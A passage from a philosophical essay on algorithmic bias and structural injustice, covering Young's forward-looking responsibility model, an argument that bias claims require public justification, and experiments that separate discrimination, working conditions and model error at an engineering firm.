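Young's answer, as Kasirzadeh explains it, is that blame is only one kind of responsibility. The liability model, familiar from law, looks back to find the agent who caused a harm. Young's social connection model looks forward, to what everyone who takes part in an unjust process should do to help change it. Young proposes four considerations for working out each person's share. In Kasirzadeh's story of Mandy and the technology company, they would apply as follows:

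- **Power.** The company can influence the housing market and the loan system far more than any resident can, so it should do more.
- **Privilege.** Its well-paid employees have benefited from the same process, and have money and time to spare.
- **Interest.** Tenants like Mandy have the most to gain from change. They share the responsibility too, though for people with little power it often amounts to criticising and pressing those with more.
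- **Collective ability.** A union, a church or a group of shareholders already has members whom it can organise.

Kasirzadeh argues that the people who choose a fairness measure should check whether it meaningfully addresses the injustice around the system. If it does not, advertising the measure may be "ethics washing". They should also compare a fairer algorithm with other remedies, which for Mandy might include cheaper housing. Kasirzadeh adds that programmers have responsibilities beyond their code, since they are also citizens who can work against unjust arrangements.

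Mandy's case is easier than Sandy's because one powerful company did much of the damage, so ordinary blame might be enough. Under the model, thousands of people in Sandy's city have a duty, but there is no standard for how much each should do. If a lender there pays for ten affordable flats when 1,000 families need one, it is unclear whether the lender has done its share. As Young recognised, the people with the most power often have an interest in keeping things as they are, so others usually have to put pressure on them.

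Kasirzadeh notes that people can deserve blame for failing to take a forward-looking responsibility seriously, which strengthens Young's answer. Perhaps nobody was at fault when the housing shortage began, but a company that has known about its part in the shortage for ten years, and could have reduced it at little cost, is at fault for doing nothing. A government can also turn the shared duty into specific ones, for instance by charging large employers a fee for each new job and spending the money on housing.

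### Whether bias claims assume equality

Someone who calls an algorithm biased usually means that somebody should repair it, stop using it or compensate the people it harmed. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* builds an objection on this fact. It applies to laws, official guidelines, ethics committees and activism, but exempts academic debate and a chief executive's decision about her own company's product. The argument runs:

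1. In these public settings, calling an algorithm biased makes a moral demand on other people.
2. People may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. A disagreement is reasonable if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality.
3. The dominant accounts of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is wrong in itself, and that anyone who contributes to an unjust situation acts wrongly.
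4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.
5. It is therefore wrong to impose these accounts on others, even if they are true.

The paper illustrates the first assumption with a test for serious diabetic eye disease. Trained staff detect 90% of cases in every ethnic group. An algorithm would detect 97% in group M and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would object to the new gap, but someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone might see nothing wrong. If the algorithm detected only 89% of cases in group M, it would do worse than the staff and fall below the standard of care that doctors owe each patient. The paper argues that using it on group M would then be wrong under every reasonable theory of justice, including libertarianism.

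The second assumption is that contributing to structural injustice is always wrong. The paper's counterexample is Taylor Swift, who sells more albums and tickets partly because of unjust advantages such as being white and conventionally attractive. Her sales widen unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe she acts wrongly by selling tickets. Young and Haslanger would agree, since both hold that structural injustice can exist without individual wrongdoing.

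A more complicated version of the medical example combines the two assumptions. Members of group M attend fewer screenings because discrimination at work has pushed many of them into insecure jobs and they cannot afford the time off. They make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals. The algorithm finds more cases among them than the staff did, but their share of referrals falls to 7.1% because the algorithm helps other patients even more. Lin and Chen count an AI system as biased if it exacerbates existing inequalities, so by their definition the algorithm is probably biased. The paper argues, however, that a clinic could reasonably deny responsibility for discrimination by employers.

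The paper's own definition has three conditions. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others
- its use violates distributive justice by the most permissive of the reasonable standards
- nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves the users neglecting their responsibilities

Under the definition's first condition, a lender's model that used race as a predictor would not count as biased if it were equally accurate for Black and white applicants, even though the paper treats direct discrimination as an obvious case of bias. Whether the condition is met also depends on the outcome variable. The health algorithm was about equally accurate for both races at predicting cost, but not at measuring illness.

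The argument also does not affect a large part of the structural reading. People with very different politics could accept the causal claim that fewer members of a group can repay loans because employers refused them permanent jobs. The paper itself points out that libertarians can regard an inequality as unjust if it goes back to slavery or to laws that restricted Black people's rights.

The public justification requirement is itself a moral demand, addressed to regulators and activists, and philosophers disagree about it. According to *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, imposing a disputed demand is authoritarian because it treats people as if one could push them around. An applicant rejected by employers and then by a lender could make the same complaint about a rule that protects the lender until its conduct is wrong under every reasonable theory. The paper accepts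 that the least demanding reasonable theory determines what can be demanded, which favours whoever benefits from current practice.

The objection has more force against Green's procedure, which asks officials to identify unjust hierarchies and then act on their findings. Green says his approach is closest to relational egalitarianism, the view that justice is mainly about people relating as equals. He also accepts that people dispute what social justice means and that it can conflict with other values, such as liberty. He expects supporters to argue for their view in politics, as people do for most contested policies.

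### Whether statistics avoid the same charge

The charge does not apply to the statistical reading when it is used only to describe. The paper considers a descriptive definition, which calls an algorithm biased if its accuracy differs between groups, but rejects it because it does not imply anything about what anyone should do. New York's hiring audits are similarly descriptive, since they have no pass mark.

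A regulator who says that a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 is too low needs a reason to want more equal rates and a reason to compare these groups rather than others. Requiring only calibration is also a choice, because a lender with calibrated scores can still refuse people whose low incomes come from discrimination.

Requiring equal error rates is open to the levelling-down objection, which the paper raises against egalitarian theories of justice. A society can become more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off, and critics deny that such a change is good in any way. The court that equalised false positive rates by wrongly flagging 120 more people in the second group would have made those people worse off without helping anyone.

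How controversial a claim of bias is therefore depends more on the case than on whether the reading is statistical or structural. Nearly everyone would object to a hospital that overlooks sick patients because its software predicts the wrong quantity. People disagree much more about whether a lender should lose money to offset discrimination by employers, and they will still disagree if the evidence is a history of the local job market rather than an approval rate.

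### Haslanger and Madva on structures and individuals

In Haslanger's example, Lisa leaves her job after having a baby because women in her community earn less. The philosopher Thomasson (2016) writes that if we explain such decisions by free choice alone, there is no injustice to address, but if we attribute them to "society", we risk being "painfully imprecise" and failing to respect the autonomy of the women who make them.

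An auditor could make the second mistake at the engineering firm, where women's ratings average 64 and men's average 70. After reading about childcare and working hours, the auditor might blame social structure without checking whether one of the managers is marking women down or whether an error in the model makes its predictions for women too low.

As Thomasson reports, Haslanger considers individualistic and structural explanations compatible, though she thinks structural ones are in many ways preferable. Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, describes an individualistic explanation as one that appeals only to a thing and its own properties, and a structural explanation as one that appeals to the structures in which the thing is embedded. In her handout *Social Explanation and Social Structure*, Haslanger adds that the actions of individuals, and the relations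 between them, partly make up a social structure. A manager who marks women down can therefore be part of the structure that holds women back.

The review article *Social structural explanation* distinguishes structural explanations that depend on people's psychology from those that do not. Black women at General Motors, for instance, would have lost their jobs under its seniority rule in the 1970s whatever the managers believed. But when employers avoid hiring women because they expect them to leave, the pattern might weaken if that belief changed.

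The philosopher Alex Madva rejects the view that policymakers should prioritise structural reforms over individual ones when they try to combat injustices such as racism. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Alex Madva's "A Plea for Anti-Anti-Individualism"*, to which Haslanger contributed a commentary, calls this view "structural prioritism". Madva argues that structural reforms need changes in individuals to succeed, so it is a mistake to rank either kind of reform above the other. Haslanger has argued that people's patterns of thought and action often cannot change until structures do, and that lasting change requires structural reform.

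Both could be right about the firm. Training managers to rate fairly will not help women who miss the best projects because those projects require late client calls. Even if the firm moves the calls to the daytime, a manager who thinks women are poor engineers can still rate their work too low.

Risk scores in American courts give Madva some support. Green reports that these scores have not increased pretrial release as much as reformers expected, largely because judges respond to them in punitive and racially biased ways. The effect of the reform therefore depended on the judges. In the Kentucky study, however, the racial gap in release arose mainly between counties, so judges who treated Black and white defendants differently cannot explain most of it.

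### Evidence that separates the two

According to the philosopher Lauren Ross, a social structure can explain an outcome by acting as a causal constraint. This suggests changing either the constraint or the people while keeping the other the same. The engineering firm could use both methods to investigate its six-point gap.

| Test | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Managers rate identical reports that carry a man's or a woman's name at random | Reports with women's names score lower | Discrimination in rating |
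| Managers exchange teams | The gap follows one manager | That manager |
| The firm moves client calls to the daytime and keeps the same managers | Women's ratings rise | Working hours |
| Analysts compare predicted ratings with the ratings employees go on to earn | Predictions for women are too low | The model |

Suppose reports with women's names score two points lower, and daytime calls raise women's ratings by four points. These two effects would account for the whole gap. If the model also predicts an average of 61 for women who go on to earn 64, it adds a three-point error. The firm would then have three separate problems, and blaming them all on structure would understate the responsibility of both the managers and the developers.

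Real results might not add up so neatly. If managers mark women down only on prestigious projects, daytime calls would bring more women onto those projects and expose them to more discrimination. The firm would then have to repeat the first test after changing the hours. Even a clear finding that many managers discriminate would not show why so many of them share the same prejudice.

Sometimes no experiment can show whether a lender meant to discriminate. In Eva's example, a bank scores applicants by ZIP code to turn away Black borrowers. Another bank might use the same score because it is cheap and every competitor uses it. The two banks' approvals, defaults and error rates could be identical, so an investigator would have to read their emails or question their staff to find out why each one used the score.
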